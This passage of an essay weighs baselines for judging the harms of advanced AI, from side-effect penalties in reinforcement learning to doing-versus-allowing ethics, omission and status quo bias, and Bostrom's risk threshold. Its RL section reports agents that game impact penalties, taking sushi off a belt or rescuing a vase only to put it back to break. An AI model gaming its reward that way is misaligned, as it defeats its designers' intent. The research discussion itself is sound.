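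Harm is also harder to measure than an effect. A trial can show that 80 patients in 100 recover on each treatment, but it can't show which of the dead would have lived untreated. Working that out requires a model of how the treatments act on individual patients. As an illustration, Richens and colleagues used such a model for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. In their calculation, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the drug's effect by 2 per cent and the expected harm by 90 per cent. A gain like that would justify the work of modelling a drug with decades of data, but nobody has a model of comparable quality for advanced AI.

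### Teaching an agent to leave things alone

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried to train reinforcement learning agents to do a job without disturbing anything else. An agent that earns points for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way if its designers didn't think to deduct points for breaking it. Since designers can't list everything an agent shouldn't break, the researchers wanted a general penalty for changing the world. To define that penalty, they had to decide what counts as leaving the world unchanged.

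Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this score at each step:

task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets the penalty's weight. With a suitable β, an agent will spend a few extra seconds walking around the vase, but will still break eggs if its job is to make an omelette. Because the penalty grows with distance from the baseline, changing the baseline can change which action scores best.

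A natural first choice of baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. The researchers tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to the other side. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it moves the world away from the starting state. With two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone.

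With the third measure, the agent left the sushi alone. That measure depended only on how easily the agent could return to the starting state. In the restaurant it never could, so the penalty was the same whatever it did and cancelled out, much as in the algebra.

The sushi problem goes away with an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for letting that happen. But this baseline creates a problem called offsetting. In another test, a vase was travelling towards the end of a belt, where it would fall and break, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so leaving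 it whole counted as a deviation from the baseline.

A simplified version shows the ranking flip. Suppose the penalty is 10 points if the vase ends up whole when it is broken in the baseline, or broken when it is whole in the baseline:

| Baseline | Rescue the vase and stop | Rescue the vase and put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (vase whole) | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Inaction (vase broken) | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 0 = 50 |

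Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at just its last step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no reason to put it back. With suitable distance measures, this baseline avoided both the sushi and vase problems.

The researchers had already noticed a weakness in it. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. With the crash as the baseline, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled anyway. Worse, according to Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) in *SafeLife 1.0*, the agent might conclude that the least disruptive thing to do is to take its hands off the wheel.

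Two years later, mostly the same group recommended returning to the inaction baseline that starts at the beginning, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In one example, an agent has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. A version of the stepwise baseline that accounts for delayed effects penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, and once the door is open, the vase will also break if the agent does nothing more, so the agent has no reason to go back. A baseline that starts at the beginning compares the outcome with a house where the door never opened and the vase is whole, so the agent closes the door.

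Closing the door undoes an earlier action, just as putting the vase back on the belt did. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why closing the door is good and putting the vase back is not. Opening the door was a means to the task and had unwanted consequences, whereas keeping the vase intact was the goal of the task. No baseline available at the time distinguished the two cases, so they called for a new one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that some short-term undoing is useful but that undoing old changes is dangerous, because other people may have made plans that rely on those changes.

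It can also be hard to predict what would happen if an agent did nothing. In some levels of SafeLife, a simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, a random element makes the world develop differently each time even if the agent never moves. Wainwright and Eckersley had to compare averages over 1,000 states with and without the agent, and even then two runs of doing nothing differed noticeably. The real world is at least as unpredictable. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by a few seconds and lead to a different child. Under a penalty on every difference from the baseline, almost any action would therefore count as having an enormous effect.

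These experiments used tiny worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues said that their exact distance measure was impractical for anything larger. I wouldn't draw conclusions from them about how today's AI agents behave. They are useful here because the researchers had to write "leaving things unchanged" as computer code, and each version they tried gave agents a reason to do something that no sensible person would describe that way.

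The researchers also disagreed about what a baseline is for. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write that it represents what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action. Doing nothing can lead to bad outcomes, but the agent didn't cause them, so they don't count as its side effects. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy. They object to using inaction because, if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, even a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start ends in a crash.

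Both uses are reasonable, but a baseline that is good for one can be bad for the other. Investigating whether the agent caused a crash requires knowing what would have happened without it. But a plan for when the agent gets confused has to keep the passengers alive, for example by slowing down and pulling over.

### Catastrophe compared with a world without the agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, ask how bad an AI agent's performance has to be to count as catastrophic. They reject the best possible result as a standard, because an agent can fall well short of it and still do a lot of good. They also reject the worst possible result, because an outcome can be catastrophic without being the worst possible. People who worry about AI mostly fear a system that wrecks human life while pursuing something else, but a system that set out to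 torment people would be even worse.

Instead they use two reference values. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to what they want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a player may have spent years making a city, and a random arrangement of blocks would contain nothing like it. The drop from the city to the random blocks is a full catastrophe, and smaller losses count as a fraction of it. If η (the Greek letter eta) is a number from 0 to 1, an agent's performance V is η-catastrophic when

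V ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value).

A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline value, but η will be close to zero.

For their baseline, Marklund and colleagues assume that people keep improving things after the moment when they could have deployed the agent. Their example is a 48-by-48 grid with one spot that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. People are already fairly close to the good spot, and without the agent they will keep moving closer. Staying put forever would be worth about 4.1, and the expected further progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8, compared with an orthogonal value of 0.

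An agent that froze everything as it found it would therefore score 4.1 instead of 7.8. Losing 3.7 of the 7.8 points makes it about 47 per cent catastrophic by this definition, even though nothing would be worse than on the day the agent arrived. The researchers chose the settings behind this percentage for convenience, but it shows how much the result of keeping everything unchanged can differ from the result of never building the agent, even in a world where only one thing changes.

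The figures also depend on people making progress by themselves. Marklund and colleagues expect the baseline value to exceed the orthogonal value in realistic cases, and call the exceptions contrived. This expectation is reasonable for a single agent joining a society that is doing well. It is less obviously reasonable for the decision whether to build advanced AI at all, because people disagree partly about whether humanity would otherwise keep improving things or run into some other disaster.

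By this definition, never deploying an agent can't be catastrophic at all, because not deploying it is the baseline. Longtermists who consider a permanent ban on advanced AI almost as bad as extinction are comparing the ban with the best future humanity could achieve. Marklund and colleagues rejected that standard because they were judging agents, and most agents that fall short of the best result have done nothing terrible. The two groups could agree about every possible future and still use "catastrophe" differently.

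### What "not building" could mean as a baseline

Someone who measures the effect of advanced AI against "not building it" could mean more than one baseline. They might mean the world as it is today, which is the starting-state baseline from the sushi restaurant example. Comparing a future with AI to the present would attribute to AI the ageing, wars and hot summers that would have happened anyway. A government that tried to keep the world as it was in 2026 would have to prevent much of ordinary life.

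They might mean a future in which people carry on without advanced AI. This is a better baseline, but it depends on who is doing nothing, as it did with the engineer and the parliament. If one company stops, its rivals go on building, and the question is whether their work belongs in the baseline, as it was with Alice and Eve.

The size of the effect also depends on the baseline's starting date. A company might compare each new model with a world in which it stops today, as the stepwise baseline does. Each comparison could then show only a small added danger, even if the combined danger from all its models were large, because anything its earlier models had already set in motion would count as background, like the wind after the door is open. If the company compared its whole record with a world in which it had never started, it would have to count the effects of all its models.

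A baseline that starts too early has the opposite fault. Trying to return to a world without the AI that people already use could harm those who depend on it, which was Naiff and Goel's worry about undoing old changes. The warning from the car on the bend applies to some ways of stopping more than others. Switching off software that a hospital relies on is closer to letting go of the wheel, while cancelling the training of a new model seems to me more like leaving the car in the garage.

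Finally, "not building" could be treated as the default or as the safe choice, and Krakovna's and Lindner's groups differed on this. Someone can call it the default without predicting how it would turn out, but calling it safe is a prediction about a world without advanced AI and needs evidence.

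## Whether acting and not acting deserve different standards

Suppose everyone agreed on how many people would die if companies built advanced AI and how many would die if they didn't. They could still disagree about what to do, because most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Someone who believes this could accept that a ban would let millions of people die, and still prefer the ban to building a system that would kill fewer.

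Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. They have argued for half a century about whether it matters, and even those who think it does may disagree about whether a ban on AI would do harm or allow it. Psychologists have found that people often favour inaction and familiar arrangements even when no moral principle seems to support the preference.

### Killing and letting die

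The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to a beach to rescue five people from the incoming tide. The only way to get there in time is along a narrow path, and someone walking on it can't get out of the way. Most people think the driver must stop, even though the five will drown. But if the path were clear and a sixth person were drowning at another beach, most people would let the driver leave that person and save the five. In both cases, saving the five means that one person dies, but the driver would kill the person on the path and would only fail to save the person at the other beach.

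According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot explained such cases by looking at the sequence of events that leads to a harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by removing something that would have stopped the sequence, or by not stepping in. This differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still, because an actor who fails to turn up spoils the play rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it.

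Foot thought the distinction mattered because people have negative rights, which protect them from interference, and positive rights, which entitle them to other people's help. She thought negative rights were usually stronger, so the walker's right not to be run over outweighs the swimmers' claim to a rescue.

Warren Quinn tried to explain why negative rights should be stronger than positive ones. He argued that if other people could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't support negative rights in particular, because a society could equally give people a say by protecting only the upper halves of their bodies. Fiona Woollard has tried to supply what Quinn's argument lacks. She argues that a body belongs to someone only if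 other people may neither damage it nor constantly demand its use, so people need both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it.

Jonathan Bennett questioned what the distinction between killing and letting die consists of. If someone kills a slug by pouring salt on it, almost any other movement would have left it alive, whereas if someone lets a slug die in the path of a car, almost any other movement would also have left it there. Bennett concluded that the distinction depends on how many of the available movements would have led to the harm, and it is hard to see why that number should matter morally. He thought killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid, and he saw no moral difference between the two when they are equally hard to avoid.

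Critics answer that Bennett described the wrong distinction. Suppose Henry is in a sealed room where settling dust will complete an electric circuit and blow up Bill unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Bennett's test puts Henry's stillness in the same class as stabbing and shooting, whereas most people would say that Henry lets Bill die. But staying still does seem to kill in one of Bennett's examples, where someone falls on top of another person and stays there until that person suffocates.

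James Rachels argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith. Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much justification each needs, not how bad each is without any. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter someone's house, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour.

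Quinn's reply bears on AI because hardly anyone proposes building a dangerous system, or banning a useful one, for no reason. The question is whether builders need a much stronger justification than people who hold the technology back. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, tries to clarify the distinction and defend it against some objections, but suspects that the intuitions behind it are less well founded than people would like. He considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die, and finds it hard to believe that the way someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

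### Whether a pause harms the people who die waiting

In February 2026, readers of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence argued about what to call deaths during a pause. One opponent of pausing wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A critic replied that people who don't get a new medicine have missed a benefit, but nobody has harmed them.

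The opponent answered that a cancer patient who dies because somebody blocked the cure is dead, whatever anyone calls it. The critic proposed the law as a guide. A patient can't sue a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or an agency that rejected the scientist's grant application. The patient may be right to feel angry with them, but can sue only the factory whose pollution caused the cancer.

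The opponent thought a ban was more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation than like the scientist's retirement. The scientist only declines to contribute, but the gunman uses force to stop someone else from helping, as would a government that stopped AI companies from speeding up medicine.

The critic accepted that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force was the reason. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, but without using force. Someone who forces a scientist into early retirement harms the scientist, but does not harm the people who might have benefited from later discoveries.

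The opponent then asked why lawsuits mattered at all, since nobody can sue legislators for a bad law. This objection seems right. In 1987 an American appeals court overturned awards to people with cancer who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. It did so because the law protects the government from claims over policy decisions, so the ruling didn't show that the fallout was harmless.

The critic conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but revised the claim to say that the disease harms the patient and the regulator doesn't. The critic worried that the word "harm" sets a higher bar for supporters of regulation, because a policy that does harm needs more justification than one that fails to prevent it. The critic suggested saying instead that a pause would have a cost in human lives, and noticed that Bostrom had also written "cost". The critic added that even "cost" implies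 that going ahead with AI is the default.

Much of this argument was about how close a cure must be to completion before blocking it counts as harming patients. Most people would say that a kidnapper who seizes a scientist on the way to deliver a tested cure to dying patients has harmed those patients. Hardly anyone would say the same if the kidnapper seized a promising student who might have found a cure thirty years later. Advanced AI is somewhere between these cases, and closer to the student for anyone who doubts that it will cure much.

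### Blocking a rescue

McMahan's article discusses people who remove protection that is already there or on its way. In one of his cases, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net below, but the person's enemy pulls it away. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village, and phones to cancel the gift. The enemy seems to kill the person who jumped, while the man who cancels the gift seems only to let the villagers die.

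According to McMahan, removing help counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the help either needed more effort from them or had not started to work. Otherwise it counts as doing harm.

The rule gives these results if we extend it to AI:

| Case | Did they provide the help? | Was it already in place? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor cancels a gift | Yes | No | Allows harm |
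| An enemy removes the firefighter's net | No | Yes | Does harm |
| An AI company cancels its own project | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| A government withdraws its own research grant | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| A government bans companies from building AI | No | No | Does harm |

The critic was therefore right about the refused grant, and the opponent of pausing has a point about the ban. Other accounts lean the same way. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as separate from both doing harm and allowing it. He thinks it is no worse than allowing harm, except where the resources needed for the rescue don't belong to the person who blocks it. That exception would apply to the ban, because governments don't own the companies' data centres. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category, and think people should accept greater burdens to avoid blocking a rescue than to avoid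 standing by.

But none of this shows that a ban would be wrong. If a police officer stopped Foot's driver on the way to the beach, the five people would drown. She would have blocked a rescue that she wasn't providing, in a vehicle that she didn't own, so by McMahan's rule she would have harmed them. Yet few people would blame her, because the driver was about to run over the walker and had no right to.

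Supporters of a ban think the government would be in the officer's position, but the driver was certain to kill people, whereas building AI carries only a chance of doing so. Police officers let ambulances through, although every fast journey slightly endangers pedestrians. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a billion, a ban is like stopping an ambulance. If it is one in five, the officer's case is the better comparison, and the people AI might save are also among those it might kill. The opponent of pausing admitted that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low.

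Consent can also affect whether an act is wrong. Quinn's argument about having a say over one's own body explains why it is wrong to operate on an unwilling stranger, even successfully. One reader complained that Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery left out what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but nobody could refuse superintelligence for themselves alone, as a patient can refuse surgery.

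The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral view of an act affected whether they classed it as doing or allowing. This is another reason not to rely on the labels, since someone who already thinks a ban is wrong may say that it harmed people, while someone who supports it may say that the same people missed a benefit.

### The Paralysis Argument

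Some people oppose building AI because nobody can foresee all the harm it might do. This reason applies to almost everything people do. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that if doing harm is worse than allowing it, unforeseeable harms seem to forbid even a drive to the supermarket.

Their argument begins with a shopper whose car slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. As Naiff and Goel also pointed out, even a slight delay can change which child is conceived. That child will grow up, delay other people and change who exists in the next generation. One trip might not alter any conception, but it has a real chance of doing so.

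Some of the new people will kill somebody. American motorists each have three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so a hundred new motorists will have roughly one fatal accident between them. Over the centuries, one trip for milk could lead to thousands of deaths. It could also prevent about as many, because the dangerous drivers who would otherwise have lived are never born.

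MacAskill and Mogensen then add the moral principles that doing harm is worse than allowing it and that harming people matters more than benefiting them. Without the second, Foot's driver could justify killing the walker by pointing to the benefit for the five swimmers. They also argue that doing good is no better than allowing it. If someone has the only vial of a drug and can either save one patient with it or let a colleague use it to save five, the colleague should obviously have it. So people get no extra credit for doing good themselves, which might otherwise offset the extra blame for doing harm.

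With invented weights, the result looks like this:

| Choice | A later death | A later life saved | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the supermarket | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The shopper has no reason to expect more deaths from driving than from staying at home. But the shopper would be doing any harm that follows from driving and only allowing any harm that follows from staying at home, so each unforeseeable effect counts against the trip. If there are a thousand of them, the trip scores −1,000, which outweighs the benefit of a carton of milk. Even saving a child's life wouldn't justify the trip, because the child and all the child's descendants will also have unforeseeable effects. The safest course is to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen note that the ideal death in Jain ethics is to sit motionless until one starves, because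 this harms nothing.

Everyday life has been compared to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves somebody's life, a high roll kills somebody, and the roller gets a dollar either way. Most people would refuse to roll. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) mentions the natural reply that unforeseen benefits are just as likely as unforeseen harms. That reply fails for the same reason that the chance of saving a life doesn't justify rolling the dice.

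MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should sit still is absurd, and that avoiding it requires giving up part of ordinary morality.

The simplest solution, which the philosopher James Lenman recommends, is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen respond by imagining a button that has a very small chance of killing one person. Someone might reasonably press it for a modest benefit, but should reconsider on learning that it has the same small chance of killing a million people. So there is no fixed probability below which people may ignore a risk. This is a good argument against a cut-off, but it doesn't show that people must count effects when they have no evidence about them in either direction.

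Another reply is that the shopper isn't responsible for what other people freely do. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the shopper to an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator. The dealer does wrong even though soldiers fire the guns and a rival would otherwise have made the sale. But unlike the dealer, who knows what the weapons are for, the shopper knows nothing about the motorists of 2300.

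Bennett's account suggests that the shopper can't avoid the problem by staying at home, because the whole future also depends on the shopper keeping still. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that each death in that future might have happened anyway, even if the exact combination wouldn't have. They admit they aren't completely sure the argument favours keeping still. If it doesn't, they think it would still imply that we must do something nearly as unpleasant, such as live without plans.

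Charlotte Unruh's answer seems the most promising. She argues that the special rule against doing harm doesn't cover behaviour that, judged in advance, puts nobody at greater risk. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person in the distant future as to kill them, so nobody has a complaint.

MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply and rejected it because of a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A town can buy a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still must not buy it. This case may not refute Unruh's version, because the ambulance makes each person more likely to be run over and killed by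 it, even though it makes them less likely to die overall.

Building superintelligence is more like buying the ambulance than going shopping, because it would expose everyone to a new danger and, Bostrom argues, could still raise their life expectancy. Anyone who would refuse the ambulance has a reason to refuse superintelligence, even if Bostrom is right about life expectancy. But accepting the ambulance because every resident can expect to gain means giving up one of the main moral objections to building superintelligence.

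MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to act for the sake of the distant future. Someone working to prevent human extinction expects to improve the long run, and that expected improvement can outweigh the unforeseeable harm. But a person would then have to devote practically every action to future generations, which is far more than most people think morality requires.

Whichever solution is best, unforeseeable harm is a poor reason to prefer not building AI, because campaigning for a ban and enforcing it would delay traffic and change who exists just as surely as building a data centre would. Opponents of AI need evidence of a particular danger, which most of them think they have.

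### Vaccines, tennis and omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from not acting as less bad than equal harm from acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child.

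A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept a vaccine death rate of up to 9 in 10,000. Most people set a limit well below that, and many would have refused a vaccine that killed 5 in 10,000 or fewer. A parent whose limit is 5 in 10,000 counts a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu.

People became even more reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine could kill only children in a certain risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show which children were in that group. Adding a similar risk group for the flu made no difference.

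The distinction between doing and allowing is much harder to defend here than in the case of Foot's driver, though a defender might say that these parents were simply applying it. Quinn wanted to stop people from sacrificing one person to benefit others, whereas the vaccine endangers and protects the same child. A child who could choose would presumably pick the lower chance of dying. AI is more like the vaccine, because the people it endangers would also receive much of the benefit, but the comparison is weaker for people who expect to gain little or who would refuse the gamble.

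In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) kept the intentions and the outcome the same and varied only whether a person acted. In one story, a tennis player, John, wants his opponent Ivan to eat a salad dressing that will make Ivan ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when Ivan chooses it himself, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet, and the other 23 saw no difference. Across the study, people who excused omissions also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes, a view some philosophers share.

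In a preregistered replication with 313 people, each participant read only one ending, so nobody could compare them. People still judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples found an average difference of 0.45, with an uncertainty range from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger when people judged somebody's morality than when they made decisions themselves. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results.

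The evidence about real vaccination decisions is weaker. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) posted questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and about half replied. Parents who hadn't vaccinated were more likely to show omission bias, but they were also more likely to believe that the vaccine was the more dangerous choice. That belief could explain their refusal without any bias. Connolly and Reb dispute the usual interpretation of this research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?*

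The bias also depends on the outcome. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov asked people to evaluate choices with known results. People always judged acts more harshly than omissions when the choice led to the worse outcome, but the gap shrank or reversed when it led to the better one. This would help explain why a company that caused a disaster with AI could expect far more blame than one that let patients die by waiting. A company that used AI to find a cure might also get more credit than a cautious company would get for avoiding a disaster.

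None of this shows whether the moral distinction is sound, though some philosophers think it does. They point to an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent chose the certain 200. Another group could let 400 die for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option, although the outcomes were the same. If wording can change people's choices this much, perhaps people also see killing as a loss and letting die as a missed gain.

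Kamm replies with a case where everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes will soon overrun a town, and a driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote. The only way to arrive in time is to run over a healthy person in the road. Death would be a loss for any of the six, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one. So the moral distinction between killing and letting die can't just be a preference for avoiding losses, though it could be a mistake of some other kind.

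### Preferring whatever is already there

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser studied status quo bias by asking people to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle. They could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some people inherited cash, while others inherited money with much of it already in one of the four investments and could switch at almost no cost. People were much more likely to choose an investment if the great-uncle had already chosen it.

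Researchers found the same pattern in two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their existing service, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one at the higher price. Some customers may have moved to a place or bought equipment that suited their supply, but it is hard to believe this explains such a large difference.

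In 2021, researchers reran four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with two groups of about 300 Americans. They found strong support for status quo bias in three, including the one about an inheritance. In the fourth, a choice between car colours, people showed no clear preference for the colour they already had.

Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so status quo bias and omission bias are easy to confuse. Ritov and Baron later separated them with stories in which things would change unless somebody acted. People tended to prefer inaction even though it led to change.

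Omission bias should make a legislator reluctant to ban AI, because a harmful ban would be the legislator's own act. Status quo bias should have the opposite effect, because a ban would preserve a world without superintelligence. Opponents of caution usually mention only status quo bias, but either could distort the decision.

### The reversal tests

Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has good reasons for preferring the current state of affairs. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, they are asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think a reduction would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

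The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values and only a few are likely to be the best available. It would be surprising if the current value were one of them, unless something had pushed it there.

For AI, the quantity would be how capable the best systems are. Someone who opposes stronger systems should say whether they would also like to go back to weaker ones. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Today's systems are much stronger, so a signatory who now wants to stop at the current level should be able to say whether returning to GPT-4 would be better. If someone keeps judging the current level to be the right one as AI advances, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

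Some opponents of AI would happily go back, so the test doesn't show that they are biased. Others have a good reason not to, because they may think that AI is useful up to some unknown level and deadly beyond it. They only have to claim that each further step could be the fatal one, not that today's level is the best. A signatory might add that, judging by the last three years, the dangerous level is higher than they had feared. These answers could be wrong, but they aren't signs of bias.

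Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test for people who think any change would be bad. In their example, a chemical has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset this with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. If people wouldn't then damage their own brains to return to the original level, it seems that greater intelligence is good, and they should want the treatment even without the chemical.

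A similar case for AI might involve a fault that slowly makes every computer chip less reliable. Engineers train stronger models to make up for the errors, so hospitals and businesses get the same performance as before. Then someone finds a way to repair the chips, which will make the models more capable than any that exist today. Should the engineers weaken the models before the chips are repaired?

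Most people would probably keep a small gain, which suggests that a small improvement is also worth having today. If repairing the chips would turn the models into a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control, an opponent of building one would say that the engineers must weaken the models, which is consistent with opposing superintelligence now. The test therefore can't settle the argument about superintelligence, though it can expose someone who objects to every improvement.

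It also has a weakness when the person answering has omission bias. In both stories, the increase happens if everyone does nothing, and returning to the old level requires somebody to act. People might accept the increase because they dislike interfering rather than because they think it is good. One way to check would be to change the story so that the increase happens only if somebody presses a button.

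Bostrom and Ord recognised that a person can have good reasons to resist change in both directions, such as the harm done by the transition itself. Moving to stronger AI could put people out of work, and moving back could break systems that businesses rely on. The double reversal test is meant to deal with this, because returning to the old level would also be a transition. But Christian Weidemann has objected that the harms of getting to a new state may be what people need to weigh, and that the test can draw attention away from them. Temporary harm is a weak objection to a lasting improvement, but a transition to superintelligence could cause extinction, which is permanent.

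Risk is another good reason, and it differs between building more advanced AI and returning to earlier AI. People know roughly what the world was like with the AI of 2023, but not what it would be like with superintelligence. Someone can oppose going forward because it is dangerous and oppose going back because it would take away useful tools. Together, these reasons could make the present level the best choice for now, so preferring it need not be a sign of bias.

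The philosopher Jacob Nebel went further in 2015 and argued that a preference for the status quo can be rational. People commonly prefer to keep a friend or a painting even when they could have a somewhat better one instead, and Nebel thinks it would be strange to call all of them irrational. His defence relies partly on Cohen's view that existing valuable things deserve some loyalty. Someone who holds this view can fail the reversal test without making a mistake, because a change in either direction would destroy something they have reason to keep.

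Nebel's argument helps opponents of AI only if what they want to keep is valuable and would survive without AI. It gives nobody a reason to preserve a disease or the current speed of computer chips. It might support keeping human control over government, or work that people find meaningful, if advanced AI would end them. But like Cohen's view, it also supports saving the people a cure would keep alive.

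## What the baseline does to the sums for building or delaying advanced AI

A cure that keeps people alive may be worth some risk of killing everyone, and Bostrom tries to calculate how much. His sums count only people who are already alive. He doesn't think this is a complete view of ethics, but he wants to know what follows from it.

### The 97 per cent threshold

In his simplest model, people either build superintelligence at once or never build it. Call the average person's remaining years of life L₀ without it and L₁ with it, and call the chance that it kills everyone immediately p. People who never build it can expect L₀ more years. People who build it have a chance of 1 − p of getting L₁ years and otherwise get none, so they can expect (1 − p) × L₁. Building it therefore gives them longer lives on average if

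(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, which is the same as p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has a roughly 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

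The same formula applies to Russian roulette. Someone who survives a round lives no longer than someone who declined to play, so L₁ equals L₀ and the highest acceptable risk is zero. People who prefer the roulette comparison to the surgery comparison may therefore disagree with Bostrom about what success would bring as well as the danger.

The threshold falls quickly if success adds fewer years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. One reader of the paper asked what would happen if the rich kept the treatment for themselves. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000.

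The formula also counts failure as instant death, which scores zero. Another reader worried about something worse, such as a small group using superintelligence to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would be 49 per cent. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, and people could then accept a higher chance of getting its goals wrong.

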